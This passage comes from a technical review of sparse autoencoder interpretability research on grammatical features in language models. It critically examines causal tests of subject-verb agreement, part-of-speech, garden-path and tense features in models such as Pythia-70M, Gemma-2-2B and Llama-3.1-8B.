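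For subject-verb agreement, F3 as printed fails because the model still prefers the grammatical sentences after the ablation. If F3 is instead measured as a change, the effect (0.2627 − 0.2291 = 0.0336) is in the predicted direction and removes about a fifth of the original margin, but this is not significantly more than the random control removes. F2 fails either way because the grammatical sentences change by 0.229, far above the limit of 0.05.

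Eight phenomena in the table meet F3 as printed, but in 12, ablating the candidates lowers the margin by more than the random control does. Island effects meet the printed criterion even though the ablation strengthened the preference for the grammatical sentences. In seven of the eight, GPT-2 already preferred the ungrammatical sentences on average before ablation. Ablating the candidates reversed the average preference only for filler-gap dependencies. GPT-2 gets 80% of all pairs right, so a minority of pairs with large reversed margins presumably pulls down some of these averages.

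The choice of formula matters less for statistical significance, because comparing the candidates with the random control cancels the unedited margin. Five of the phenomena that differ significantly from that control pass F3 as printed. If F3 used the change in margin instead, determiner-noun agreement would also pass. Binding probably would too, but its published control value doesn't fit the other numbers in its row.

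No phenomenon in the table passes all three criteria, because all 13 fail F2. Irregular forms fail it even though the candidate features changed the grammatical sentences by only 0.016, well within the limit of 0.05. They fail because this change was significantly smaller than the 0.029 from the random control, and F2 counts any significant difference from the control as a failure. If F2 used only the 0.05 limit, irregular forms would meet all three criteria, though the rise for ungrammatical sentences was not significant.

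The table also conflicts with the earlier count of one significant triple pass in GPT-2. Hardy and Padó attribute such differences to the rule for choosing layers, since the detailed results use the layer that meets the most criteria for each phenomenon. But that rule should pick a layer that meets all three criteria whenever one exists, so the triple pass is hard to rely on.

The formula could matter more in the Gemma models. In the 4-billion-parameter model, three phenomena passed F1 and F2 together with significance, but none passed F3. Some might pass if F3 measured the change. Hardy and Padó's negative conclusion holds up well for the detailed GPT-2 results but is less certain for Gemma. It also applies only to error detectors, which can affect only the words after an error. It provides little evidence about features that mark a subject as plural before the verb.

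### Use in ordinary sentences

A feature can pass a test of its effect on the verb without playing any part in the agreement under study. For example, Solinsky and Pakhomov found that switching on feature 4:mlp:961, in the fifth layer of Pythia-70M (layers are numbered from zero), promoted plural verbs. They measured this effect over hundreds of verb pairs and many sentences, using full interventions instead of gradient estimates, so it was not specific to "is" and "are" or to one sentence.

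The problem appeared only in the feature's values on the last token without any intervention. The table uses invented values to compare the observed pattern with the pattern a subject-number feature would show.

| Beginning | Subject-number feature | Feature like 4:mlp:961 |
|---|---|---|
| The man that the dog sees | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| The man that the dogs see | 0.3 | 4.0 |
| The men that the dog sees | 4.0 | 0.3 |
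| The men that the dogs see | 4.0 | 4.0 |

The next verb has to agree with "man" or "men", but the feature tracks "dog" or "dogs". If the model relied on this feature here, it would choose the wrong verb in the two middle rows, so the researchers ruled the feature out.

Solinsky and Pakhomov now require a candidate's natural values to fall into two separate ranges, one where the supposed role applies and one where it doesn't. Swapping a candidate's values between paired sentences already tests much of this. For example, 4:mlp:961 has nearly the same value in "The man that the dog sees" and "The men that the dog sees", so swapping it would change almost nothing. Setting it to an arbitrary high value hides this problem because the plural signal then comes from the experimenter rather than the subject. Using sentences in which both nouns have the same number would also hide it.

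### Testing many features

Even a good criterion produces false positives if researchers apply it often enough. A test with a 5% error rate would pass about 1,638 of 32,768 features that have no effect. Trying several layers, tokens and strengths and reporting the best result increases the risk of false positives. Choosing candidates and measuring their effects on the same sentences also increases it, because this favors candidates that scored well by chance. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* avoids this reuse by training the autoencoder, choosing the features and testing the interventions on separate text.

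The strictest remedy is to divide the permitted error rate by the number of tests, as Hardy and Padó did to get their significance threshold of 0.00025. This makes even one false positive unlikely but can miss many real effects. Researchers can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the features they report. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) points out that none of the usual ways of validating features, including causal interventions, controls this rate. It proposes using model-X knockoffs, which are artificial copies of each feature that have the same correlations with the other features but no additional information about the outcome. A real feature has to predict the outcome better than its copy. This guards against chance associations but doesn't test whether the model uses the feature.

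In *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, Khera applies error control to ablations. Each feature's score starts at 1 and rises or falls with the evidence from the ablations. If the feature has no effect, the chance that its score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however many sentences the researcher adds. The researcher can therefore watch the results and stop at any point, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test.

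When many features are tested at once, the score each one needs depends on how many pass. With 89 candidates and a false discovery rate of 5%, each of six reported features must score at least 89/(0.05 × 6), or about 297. Khera found six on GPT-2's indirect-object task, while knockoffs found none on the same data. This version of knockoffs assumed that activations follow a bell curve, which fits poorly when features are usually zero, so the comparison may understate what knockoffs can do.

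*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides confidence intervals that remain valid even when researchers stop early. Researchers can also focus on cases that look likely to fail, provided the calculation corrects for how those cases were chosen. For agreement, an experimenter who notices trouble with attractors could test more of those sentences without biasing the overall estimate. But such methods account only for sampling error. If random vectors break a link as often as the features do, as with Pythia-70M's query vectors, testing more sentences will only make the misleading effect more statistically certain.

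## Tests of number features in subject-verb agreement

Most of the evidence on sparse features and grammatical number comes from three studies, which chose their features in different ways. Marks and colleagues ranked features by their estimated effect on the verb. Solinsky and Pakhomov chose features that matched the subject's number, then measured their effects. Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features that influenced a probe, then used a few of them to change the model's translations.

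### Features ranked by effect

Marks and colleagues used four types of sentence beginning, adapted from a 2021 study by Finlayson and colleagues, to search for agreement features in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

| Sentence type | Example | Noun that controls the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | parents |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | secretaries |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | athlete |
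| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | managers |

Each sentence beginning has a partner that differs only in the number of the controlling noun, so "The secretaries near the cars" is paired with "The secretary near the cars". The search treats each feature at each token as a separate node in a network, and includes the reconstruction errors as nodes too. For every node, the researchers used integrated gradients to estimate how much swapping its value between partners would change the preference margin. They averaged the estimates over all pairs and kept every node whose effect exceeded a threshold in either direction. Some of these nodes push the model towards the wrong verb.

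This ranking doesn't use a match score, but every feature on it must respond to the noun's number to some extent, because swapping a feature that has the same value in both sentences changes nothing. The ranking excludes features that respond to number but don't affect the verb.

To measure how much of the model's preference a set of nodes $C$ accounts for, the researchers set all the other nodes to their average values and computed

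$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average margin when only the nodes in $C$ work normally, $m(\emptyset)$ is the margin when none do, and $m(M)$ is the margin of the intact model. If these are 0.8, 0.2 and 3.0, faithfulness is 0.6/2.8 = 0.21.

About 100 nodes recovered more than half of the preference in Pythia, and about 500 did so in Gemma. With neurons (single positions of the model's vectors) instead of features, recovering half took about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and about 50,000 in Gemma. The researchers measured this on sentence pairs they had not used in the search. They left the first third of the network out of the evaluation because early features mostly handle specific words and the new pairs contained different words.

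The comparison is somewhat biased toward the features because each reconstruction error counts as one node, even though it is a whole vector (512 numbers in Pythia). Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this makes comparing an error with a neuron unfair. Their reverse experiment is more convincing. They kept all the errors in place and ablated only features, and removing a few eliminated the preference for the correct verb. Getting the same result with neurons required removing hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma. The errors can only have helped the model here, so they don't explain the features' advantage.

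### What the effective features respond to

To describe the features by hand, the researchers raised the threshold until the network for agreement across a relative clause had 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Both networks had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the description covers about a fifth of the preference. (It is odd that 86 nodes recover so much less than 100 do on average. Presumably this sentence type needs more nodes than the others.)

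In both models, some features on the subject detect its number, and later features promote the matching verb form. These later features fire on anything that predicts a particular verb form. Information about number also reaches the verb along another path, which involves features that detect the beginning and end of the relative clause. In Gemma, features that track the number of a whole noun phrase also contribute.

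The networks for agreement across a relative clause and across a prepositional phrase share more than 85% of their features. They overlap less with the networks for the other two sentence types, in which the verb directly follows its noun. So the models seem to have a fairly general way of carrying number across intervening words.

All these descriptions depend on human judgment. Marks and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers from an online group to rate how interpretable features and neurons were, from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on agreement across a relative clause averaged 62.3, compared with 52.8 for random features and 30.2 for the most influential neurons. The raters often described a feature by topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked a grammatical pattern such as "plural nouns".

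### A match filter before the causal test

Solinsky and Pakhomov reused all these sentence types except the simple one. With ChatGPT's help, they also wrote 200 pairs with longer relative clauses, such as "The birds that he's out in the woods looking for". All the sentences in a set have the same number of tokens, which speeds up processing, but the results may not hold for other lengths. In Pythia-70M, a feature had to pass the Cliff's delta cut-off, then the gradient filter, and finally have a strength above 0.2 in a full swap. They then used the same threshold to find which surviving features influence one another.

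The table shows the results for the embedding layer. The first number in each cell is the singularization strength, which comes from giving the plural noun the singular value, and the second is the pluralization strength. A dash means the feature was not among the important ones for that sentence type. Names beginning with "we" refer to features of the embedding layer.

| Model | Feature | Across a relative clause | Across a prepositional phrase | Within a relative clause |
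|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | we:97 | 0.64 / 0.21 | 0.63 / 0.26 | 0.74 / 0.19 |
| Pythia-70M | we:365 | 0.55 / 0.11 | 0.51 / 0.12 | 0.62 / 0.07 |
| Pythia-70M | we:1173 | 0.53 / 0.13 | 0.50 / 0.12 | 0.72 / 0.10 |
| Pythia-70M | we:108 | 0.53 / 0.11 | 0.55 / 0.15 | 0.56 / 0.04 |
| Pythia-70M | we:469 | 0.45 / 0.06 | 0.44 / 0.09 | 0.38 / 0.05 |
| Pythia-70M | we:129 | 0.40 / 0.06 | 0.37 / 0.08 | 0.42 / 0.02 |
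| Pythia-70M | we:226 | 0.30 / 0.03 | 0.33 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.01 |
| Pythia-70M | we:1972 | 0.20 / 0.08 | 0.20 / 0.06 | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | we:533 | 0.56 / 0.26 | 0.47 / 0.25 | 1.10 / 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-2B | we:18 | 0.34 / 0.03 | – | 0.64 / −0.04 |
| Gemma-2-2B | we:2645 | 0.22 / 0.01 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | we:440 | 0.46 / 0.69 | 0.33 / 0.67 | 0.88 / 0.96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | we:936 | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.21 / 0.18 | – |
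| Llama-3.1-8B | we:1121 | – | – | 0.33 / 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | we:5548 | – | – | 0.32 / 0.32 |

A word has the same embedding vector in every sentence, so these features are the same for "dogs" wherever it appears. They can mark a plural noun but not a plural subject. Later layers must determine which noun the verb should agree with.

In each of the larger models, one feature has by far the largest effect. Setting Llama's we:440 to its plural value on a singular noun moved the model's preference between 67 and 96% of the way to its preference on the plural sentence. This feature is therefore close to sufficient for the plural within a relative clause. Gemma's we:533 is better at making plural sentences singular. Its strength of 1.10 means that, on average, the swap moved the model's preference past its preference on the singular sentence, although a few pairs with small differences could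 have inflated that average.

Pythia represents the plural with eight features. Across a relative clause, their singularization strengths add up to 3.60, where 1 is the full distance from plural to singular, while their pluralization strengths add up to only 0.79. The effects of removing the features therefore overlap heavily, so removing any one of the stronger features has much of the effect that removing all eight would have.

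Some of this overlap may be geometric. Solinsky and Pakhomov point out that many of the dictionary's directions are far from perpendicular, so editing one feature also changes the measured values of others. For example, we:1173 responds mostly to objects and we:108 mostly to people. Across a relative clause, both have a singularization strength of 0.53, even though the subjects in the published examples are mostly people, such as athletes, boys and lawyers.

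The researchers don't report a random control for these strengths. Their exhaustive search of the larger models partly makes up for this by showing that a randomly chosen feature would almost never pass the threshold. Only 3 of Gemma's 16,384 embedding features and 4 of Llama's 32,768 did. But most random features probably have similar values on "dog" and "dogs", so an edit of the same size in a random direction would be a fairer comparison.

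That comparison matters most for singularization, because general disturbance can also favour singular verbs. Ten of the fifteen features in the table pass the threshold only for singularization. The evidence is stronger for the other five, which also exceed 0.2 for pluralization in at least one sentence type: we:97 in Pythia, we:533 in Gemma, and we:440, we:1121 and we:5548 in Llama.

### Two routes from the subject to the verb

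Solinsky and Pakhomov traced the path from noun to verb only in Pythia-70M. In "The man that the dog", the verb comes right after "dog", the noun that controls it, so the model doesn't have to move number information between tokens. When other words come between the noun and the verb, the model moves this information by both a direct route and a two-step route.

```
          "dogs"            "that"              "sees" (last token)

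DIRECT    plural noun ----------------------->  plural-verb features
          plural noun -----------------------|  wu:3016 (singular verbs)

TWO-STEP  plural noun ---|  2:attn:1119  ----|  4:attn:429 --> plural verb
          plural noun --->  2:attn:4007  ---->  4:attn:429 --> plural verb

          -->  raises           --|  lowers
```

On the direct route, attention carries number straight from the subject to the last token. In one case, giving the plural-noun feature 0:mlp:134 its singular value moved the plural-verb feature 5:attn:966 at the last token 75% of the way to its own singular value. (The names give the layer, the sublayer and the feature's number.)

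The most important effect at the last token is on wu:3016, a feature of the output layer that promotes singular verbs such as "is", "includes" and "focuses". The model promotes singular verbs by default, and a plural subject suppresses wu:3016. Other features promote plural verbs, but they matter less than this suppression. The researchers don't know what activates wu:3016. To find out, they would have to compare sentence beginnings that call for a verb with ones that don't.

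The two-step route passes through the token immediately after the subject, such as "that". After a singular subject, feature 2:attn:1119 is high there and suppresses 4:attn:429, which promotes plural verbs at the last token. After a plural subject, 2:attn:1119 is lower, so it suppresses 4:attn:429 less, and 2:attn:4007 is higher, which also raises 4:attn:429. The researchers found no routes with more steps. Even in the 11-token sentences, every important feature was on the subject, the next token or the last token.

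Marks and colleagues also found features with an effect on the token after the subject, and described them as detecting the start of a relative clause or prepositional phrase. That description may be incomplete, because these features could only have a swap effect if their values differed between singular and plural subjects. They probably carry some number information too, as 2:attn:1119 and 2:attn:4007 do.

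The two-step route can also push the model toward the wrong verb form. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but "boys" still makes 4:attn:429 somewhat active. When Solinsky and Pakhomov removed this feature from the last token, the preference for singular verbs increased, and much of the interference from "boys" disappeared. This fits their observation that Pythia has more trouble with "The lawyers that the minister" than with "The lawyer that the ministers". The route promotes plural verbs more strongly than singular ones, so a plural subject interferes more.

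The removal experiment is good evidence that one feature can help with agreement in some sentences and cause errors in others. But the correction was again towards singular verbs, so a random edit at the same token would have made the result more convincing.

### Plural as the marked value

Nearly all the noun features that affected the verb were high for plural nouns and low for singular ones. The only exception in the table is Llama's we:5548. In Pythia, features that were high for singular nouns turned up only in the set with long relative clauses. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark the plural and treat the singular as the default. Linguists call such a contrast privative, because one value has a mark and the other lacks it, as in the spelling of "dogs" and "dog".

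The default preference for singular verbs supports this conclusion, as does Michaelov and Arnett's finding that Pythia models favoured "is" almost everywhere before they learned agreement. But the network does mark the singular in at least one place, since feature 2:attn:1119 is highly active one token after a singular subject.

The researchers also point out that removing a plural feature usually had a larger effect than adding one, but this is weaker evidence. If a single feature were the only mark of the plural, adding it to a singular noun should work as well as removing it from a plural one. Llama's we:440 comes closest to being the only mark, and in Llama adding the feature was more effective than removing it. In Pythia, adding a feature may instead have less effect because one of the model's eight plural features isn't enough on its own.

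The autoencoder could also cause part of the pattern. If singular nouns are more common in its training data, the decoder's bias term may already represent a typical singular noun, and only the plural would need its own feature. Training an autoencoder on equal numbers of singular and plural nouns would help test this explanation.

Solinsky and Pakhomov see a parallel in people, whose brains respond more strongly to plural nouns than to singular ones in several languages. They suggest that the asymmetry comes from the language that both people and models learn from, but they don't claim that the models work like brains.

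### Number, gender and tense across languages

Although the sentences were all English, Pythia's main plural-verb feature in the output layer also promotes French "sont" ("are"), Portuguese "são" ("are") and Italian "hanno" ("have"). Brinkmann and colleagues studied this kind of sharing across languages directly, using Llama-3-8B, which was trained mostly on English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for 23 languages.

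The researchers trained one autoencoder per model, at the middle layer. For each language, they also trained a separate probe to detect each grammatical property, such as number, gender or tense, from that layer's activations. Then they estimated how much each sparse feature influenced each probe's output and kept the 32 most influential features for each probe.

Up to half of these features were the same across languages for a given property. For instance, feature 22860 was among the most influential in all 15 languages with grammatical gender. The degree of sharing was similar in the two models, so sharing doesn't seem to require a balanced mix of training languages.

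Next, they ablated the features that were influential in at least two languages. In Llama, the probes' performance fell to 61% on average. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it to 64%, almost as much. The probes depended far less on features that were influential in a single language.

Like other probe results, these don't show that the model uses the features. The researchers also chose the features for their influence on the probes, so ablating them would be expected to hurt the probes' performance. The comparison between shared and language-specific features is more useful, because it shows that the probes rely largely on information common to many languages.

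### Changing a translation with one feature

The translation experiments come closer to testing whether Llama uses a feature. Brinkmann and colleagues clamped one feature at a time, working with English, French, German and Turkish. They picked one feature per property from those shared across languages, looking for activations that were easy to interpret. Each test used 64 sentences for which Llama already preferred the correct form.

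They scored each intervention by giving the finished translation back to the model without the intervention and checking whether the probe's label had changed. So although they used the same probes, an intervention counted as a success only if it affected the translated text. By this measure, intervening on one feature often succeeded, although it often failed for some properties.

The researchers also measured selectivity as the share of translations in which no other property's probe changed its label. Unintended changes were generally very rare, even though some properties share many features. On average, two property values had 13.9% of their features in common, but singular number and masculine gender shared 40.6%. Many languages express both in a single word, as French does with "il".

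The experiments show that these directions can change the grammar of a translation quite selectively. They are only weak evidence that the model ordinarily uses the directions this way, because they had no random control and the clamped values were usually beyond the normal range.

Brinkmann and colleagues also report anecdotally that some features with a strong effect on a probe didn't have a similar effect on the generated text. They suspect that the model represents a grammatical concept and produces it through partly separate processes. A simpler explanation may be that the probes summed the activations from all the tokens in a sentence, whereas the steering changed only the last token at each step. A plural feature that matters on the noun could therefore affect the probe but have no effect at the last token.

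### What the choice of features leaves out

How each study chose its features limits what it can show about features that respond to number but don't affect the verb. Marks and colleagues selected features for their effect on the verb, which excluded any plural feature with no effect. Their results show that a small number of features can account for much of the model's agreement behaviour, but not how many other features respond to number without the model using them.

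Brinkmann and colleagues' features are closer to matches, because a feature's influence on a probe depends on the information it carries about the grammatical property, whether or not the model uses that information. The features that affected a probe but not the model's output are therefore plausible examples of matches that failed the causal test, but the researchers don't report how many of these they found or how many features they tested.

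Only Solinsky and Pakhomov apply a match filter before a causal test, so only their method could produce a failure rate. However, they don't report how many features passed the filter. Eight embedding features in Pythia passed the causal test, so the failure rate would be 20% if ten features had matched and about 98% if five hundred had. They do say that Pythia marks plural nouns with more features than affect the verb, which implies that some matches failed.

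The counts for the larger models don't fill this gap, because the exhaustive search had no match filter. In Gemma, three of all 16,384 features have a large effect on the verb, but most of the others probably have nothing to do with grammatical number.

The missing number should be easy to obtain for Pythia's embedding layer. An exhaustive search has already identified the features with large effects, so it would only require computing Cliff's delta for every feature, with no further interventions. The number is harder to obtain for later layers because the gradient filter removed some matches before anyone tested them in full, and counting all of those as failures would overstate the failure rate.

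## Tests of part-of-speech, syntactic-role and tense features

Most causal tests of grammatical categories other than number don't use minimal pairs. Researchers instead count word classes in text the model generates, ask another language model to compare two texts, or score answers to multiple-choice questions. These measures can miss small effects, and general damage to the model can look like a grammatical effect.

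### Parts of speech in an artificial grammar

Bondielli and colleagues left open whether a model uses the features that match its parts of speech. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, tested this in a small transformer that had learned an artificial fragment of English. The fragment has ten words for each of six parts of speech and very few rules:

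```
sentence     ->  noun phrase + verb phrase

noun phrase  ->  pronoun  |  noun  |  adjective + noun
                 |  noun phrase + conjunction + noun phrase

verb phrase  ->  verb  |  verb + noun phrase  |  verb phrase + adverb
                 |  verb phrase + conjunction + verb phrase
```

There is no agreement or tense. The transformer has two layers and 128-dimensional activation vectors, and more than 99% of the sentences it generates follow the rules.

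The researchers trained autoencoders on the first layer's output and looked for features that fired on one part of speech. The correlation between a feature's activation and its part of speech was 0.999 for adverbs, 0.985 for adjectives, 0.964 for verbs and 0.932 for conjunctions. They write that they found a feature for every part of speech, but they give no figure for nouns or pronouns. All four scores come from an autoencoder with 1,024 features that allows 128 to be active at once. The vector it encodes also has 128 numbers, so the code is not very sparse.

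For the causal test, the researchers clamped one feature on every token while the model generated sentences from scratch. They tried 11 values, from the negative of the feature's maximum to the maximum. Only a noun can follow an adjective in this grammar, so if the model used the adjective feature to predict the next word, clamping it to its maximum should have filled the text with nouns. But the mix of word classes and the share of grammatical sentences hardly changed at any value. Clamping the features for other parts of speech gave the same result.

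Menon and colleagues found the same in a second artificial language, made up of arithmetic expressions. One feature's activation had a correlation of 0.972 with the sequence needing exactly one more expression to be complete. The four published test sequences needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model wrote exactly that many whether they set the feature to its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum.

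These are the clearest examples so far of near-perfect matches with no visible effect. However, the test on the English fragment used no minimal pairs, and a count of word classes is a coarse measure. It could easily miss a feature that made nouns 5% more likely after an adjective. Comparing the log-probabilities of nouns and other words directly would have been more sensitive.

### A training loss for causal effects

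Menon and colleagues then changed how they trained the autoencoder, so that changes in its features would have predictable effects on the output. They added a third term to the usual penalties for poor reconstruction and for too many active features. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the feature activations at two tokens of the same sentence, and let $g$ stand for everything from the decoder to the model's output scores. The new term is

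$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{caus}} = \text{MSE}\big[\,g(\lambda f_1 + (1-\lambda) f_2),\;\; \lambda\, g(f_1) + (1-\lambda)\, g(f_2)\,\big]$$

where MSE is the mean squared difference and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives some noun a score of 4 at the first token and 0 at the second. With λ = 0.75, a blend of the two sets of features should give that noun a score of 3, and the autoencoder pays a penalty if it doesn't. The second token is always the one whose features are closest to those of the first, which keeps the changes small.

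This produced features with the expected effects only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. Strengthening an adjective feature made nouns more common. Strengthening a verb feature made verbs rarer, since a verb can't directly follow another verb in this grammar. The share of grammatical sentences fell steeply as soon as the mix of word classes changed. This drop should be expected because the researchers clamped the feature on every token, which pushed the model to write nouns where the grammar doesn't allow them. It therefore doesn't count against selectivity the way it normally would.

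The researchers attribute the missing parts of speech to the new term. This term is zero when $g$ is linear, so training favours features whose effects pass through the more linear parts of the network. The attention sublayer is highly nonlinear, while the MLP sublayer, which works on one token at a time, is closer to linear. The words that can follow an adjective, verb or adverb are the same wherever it appears. The words that can follow a noun or pronoun depend on whether it is a subject or an object, and those that can follow a conjunction depend on what it joins. The model needs attention to work out these dependencies.

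They checked this by clamping an adjective feature to its maximum and letting the change pass through only one sublayer at a time. Changing only the MLP's output gave almost the same predictions as the full intervention (a divergence of 0.0065, where 0 means identical), while changing only the attention output gave almost the same predictions as no intervention (a divergence of 0.00009).

If this explanation is right, the new loss is likely to work poorly on subject-verb agreement. A subject's number usually reaches the verb through attention, so the loss would tend to miss the features that carry it.

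The new features also make the earlier null result more convincing, because they show that the same count of word classes can detect a feature with a strong effect. The model must use information about adjectives in some form to write grammatical sentences. Presumably the first autoencoder's adjective feature captured only a small part of what the second layer reads.

### Subjects and objects in ambiguous sentences

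Hanna and Mueller (2025) came closer to a minimal-pair test in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*. They studied garden-path sentences, which at first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. The fragment "After the politician signed the bill" could continue with a comma, which makes "the bill" the object of "signed", or with "was", which makes "the bill" the subject of a new clause. "The guitarist knew the song" is similarly ambiguous, since the next token could be a full stop or "was".

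The measure is the probability of the comma or full stop minus the probability of "was". It resembles the next-token margin, but it uses probabilities instead of log probabilities, and both continuations are grammatical. It therefore shows which reading is more likely under the model, not whether a grammatical form is more likely than an ungrammatical one.

Hanna and Mueller used integrated gradients to estimate how much zeroing each feature would change the preference between the two readings, and selected features by that estimate. In Pythia-70M they kept 65 features for the "politician" type and 155 for the "guitarist" type, then labelled them by hand. Many of the early features detect single words such as "the", which should not favour either reading. Later features include ones for the subjects of embedded clauses, object nouns and the ends of subordinate clauses.

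To test the labels, they tried to reverse the model's preferred reading. The changes for the "politician" sentences were as follows:

| Feature group | New value on "signed" | New value on "bill" |
|---|---|---|
| Subject nouns | unchanged | 2.0 |
| Object nouns | unchanged | 0 |
| Ends of clauses | 2.0 | 0 |

The model switched from the comma to "was". Corresponding changes to the "guitarist" sentences switched it from "was" to the full stop. Editing the same number of random features had almost no effect in either case. The search had used only 24 sentences of each type, but the reversals also held on nearly 16,000 sentences from a larger benchmark.

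This is good evidence that the groups can control which reading Pythia prefers, but weaker evidence about their normal role, because 2.0 is about five to seven times the average activation of such features in these sentences, counting cases where they were inactive. The researchers also changed whole groups together, so the result doesn't show what any single subject or object feature does. They wrote unambiguous versions of each sentence, such as "After the politician rejected the bill" and "After the politician arrived the bill", but did not use them in the interventions. Swapping feature values between those versions would test the same groups at natural strengths.

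The replication in Gemma-2-2B shows that a preference can reverse without the other reading becoming likely. When the researchers raised the object features to 100 for the "guitarist" sentences, the probability of the full stop rose from 0.000005 to 0.004 and that of "was" fell to 0.000000001. The log-probability margin in favour of the full stop is therefore large, about 15, even though the two continuations together have less than half a percent of the probability. Hanna and Mueller acknowledge that other words have probably overtaken both.

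They also found that in the ambiguous sentences, features for both readings were usually active at the same time, with more than half of each group firing on average. So a subject feature that fires on "bill" does not show that the model treats "bill" as the subject, because that may be only one of several readings the model represents.

The researchers trained probes to predict the grammatical relation between the verb and the final noun, then ranked features by their influence on each probe. In the two layers with the clearest grammatical features, this ranking recovered roughly 35 to 45% of the features they had selected for their effect on the model, while a random ranking would have recovered almost none. For this contrast, the information that probes can detect is a reasonable but far from complete guide to what the model uses.

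The features that influenced Gemma's choice of the next word barely overlapped with those that influenced its answers to follow-up questions about the sentences, such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled." Ablating the next-word features mostly left its accuracy on these questions unchanged.

### Past tense and linking verbs in free text

Jing and colleagues are among the few who chose features by match score first and then intervened. From the 145 phenomena they searched, they chose six and intervened on the three features with the highest FRC (their combined score for sufficiency and necessity) for each. Their results table lists only five. An appendix mentions a metaphor feature that is missing from the table, but its report on metaphor fits the table's entry for simile, so the two may be the same.

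The researchers did not use minimal pairs here either. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a short text in response to a prompt, once normally and once with the feature set to 10 (amplification) or 0 (ablation). GPT-4o then judged which text showed the phenomenon more prominently. The researchers used GPT-4o because people could not easily see any difference. Amplification succeeded if the phenomenon became more prominent, and ablation if it became less so.

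| Phenomenon | Amplification | Random control | Ablation | Random control | FIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 12% | 4% | 48% | 44% | 8.3 |
| Linking verb | 52% | 24% | 48% | 40% | 22.9 |
| Causality | 32% | 20% | 40% | 36% | 12.0 |
| Simile | 72% | 52% | 48% | 52% | 6.9 |
| Politeness | 60% | 32% | 44% | 20% | 46.9 |

The last column, feature intervention confidence (FIC), combines the four success rates. With $T$ for the chosen features and $C$ for the random control, it is

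$$E_{\text{amp}} = \frac{T_{\text{amp}} - C_{\text{amp}}}{1 - C_{\text{amp}}} \qquad E_{\text{abl}} = \frac{T_{\text{abl}} - C_{\text{abl}}}{T_{\text{abl}}} \qquad \text{FIC} = \frac{2\,E_{\text{amp}}\,E_{\text{abl}}}{E_{\text{amp}} + E_{\text{abl}}}$$

For the past tense, $E_{\text{amp}}$ is (0.12 − 0.04)/0.96 = 0.083 and $E_{\text{abl}}$ is (0.48 − 0.44)/0.48 = 0.083. FIC is therefore also 0.083, or 8.3 on the table's scale of 0 to 100.

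Jing and colleagues report 50 trials per phenomenon, which implies that amplifying the past-tense features succeeded 6 times, compared with 2 for the control. If the two success rates were equal, a gap at least this large would appear about 27% of the time. Ablating the features succeeded 24 times, compared with 22 for the control, which is no evidence of a difference.

The number of trials may have been even smaller. With 50 trials, the rates should be multiples of 2%, but all 20 rates in the table are multiples of 4%. This would happen by chance about one time in a million, so the true number was probably 25. The counts for amplification would then be 3 and 1.

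A gap between two rates must be about 20 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance with 50 trials, and about 28 points with 25 trials. Four of the ten gaps in the table reach 20 points, and only one of those, for the amplification of linking verbs, concerns a grammatical category. None of the gaps from ablating grammatical features is close to 20 points. The researchers conclude that all six features "exhibit clear causal effects", which is a much stronger claim than these results support.

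FIC also has a flaw that makes it a poor score for comparing features. When an effect goes in the wrong direction, the formula replaces it with half its absolute value, so that the score doesn't drop to zero. This means that a larger effect in the wrong direction gives a higher score. Suppose that ablating the simile features had succeeded only 24% of the time, against 48% for the control. Ablation would then have clearly backfired, yet FIC would rise to 45.5, close to the best score in the table. (The published simile score is also slightly off. The formula gives 7.6, not 6.9.)

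Amplifying the feature to a value of 10 probably explains part of the poor past-tense result. The past-tense feature in the table is in layer 8, where the features selected for English morphology reached an average maximum of only 0.35, so 10 is nearly 30 times a typical peak. For the politeness feature, near the end of the network, 10 is about five times a typical peak. In the published past-tense example, the amplified text contains many past forms but no longer makes sense. The judge is told to consider accuracy and fit with the context as well as frequency, so such a text can easily lose to the normal one.

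Jing and colleagues suggest that ablation did little because other features compensated for the missing one. But when they ablated up to four simile or politeness features together, the effect relative to the random control hardly grew, so features in the same layer don't seem to have compensated. Features in other layers could still have done so.

### Tense as a multiple-choice question

A larger experiment on the same model used a more objective measure. In *TenseLoC*, Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to fill in sentences such as "Yesterday, the dog ___ at the mailman" by choosing between "barks", "barked" and "will bark". They looked for features that pointed towards words like "did" and "will" and also helped a classifier predict tense. They kept the features that improved the model's accuracy on 30 practice questions per tense. They then tested these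 features on 500 new questions, multiplying their activations by 2 or 5 to strengthen them and by 0.1 to weaken them.

The table shows the share of correct answers. The researchers intervened in layer 15, layer 16 or both, so the third column shows the best result from six settings and the last column covers three settings.

| Target tense | Features unchanged | Best result when strengthened | Results when weakened |
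|---|---|---|---|
| English past | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.80–0.81 |
| English present | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.37–0.39 |
| English future | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.74–0.77 |
| German past | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.63–0.67 |
| German present | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.57–0.72 |
| German future | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.36–0.45 |

The gains for the English present and future are too large to be sampling noise. Weakening the English features had very little effect, and the researchers suspect that redundant features make up for the loss. Jing and colleagues reported the same asymmetry.

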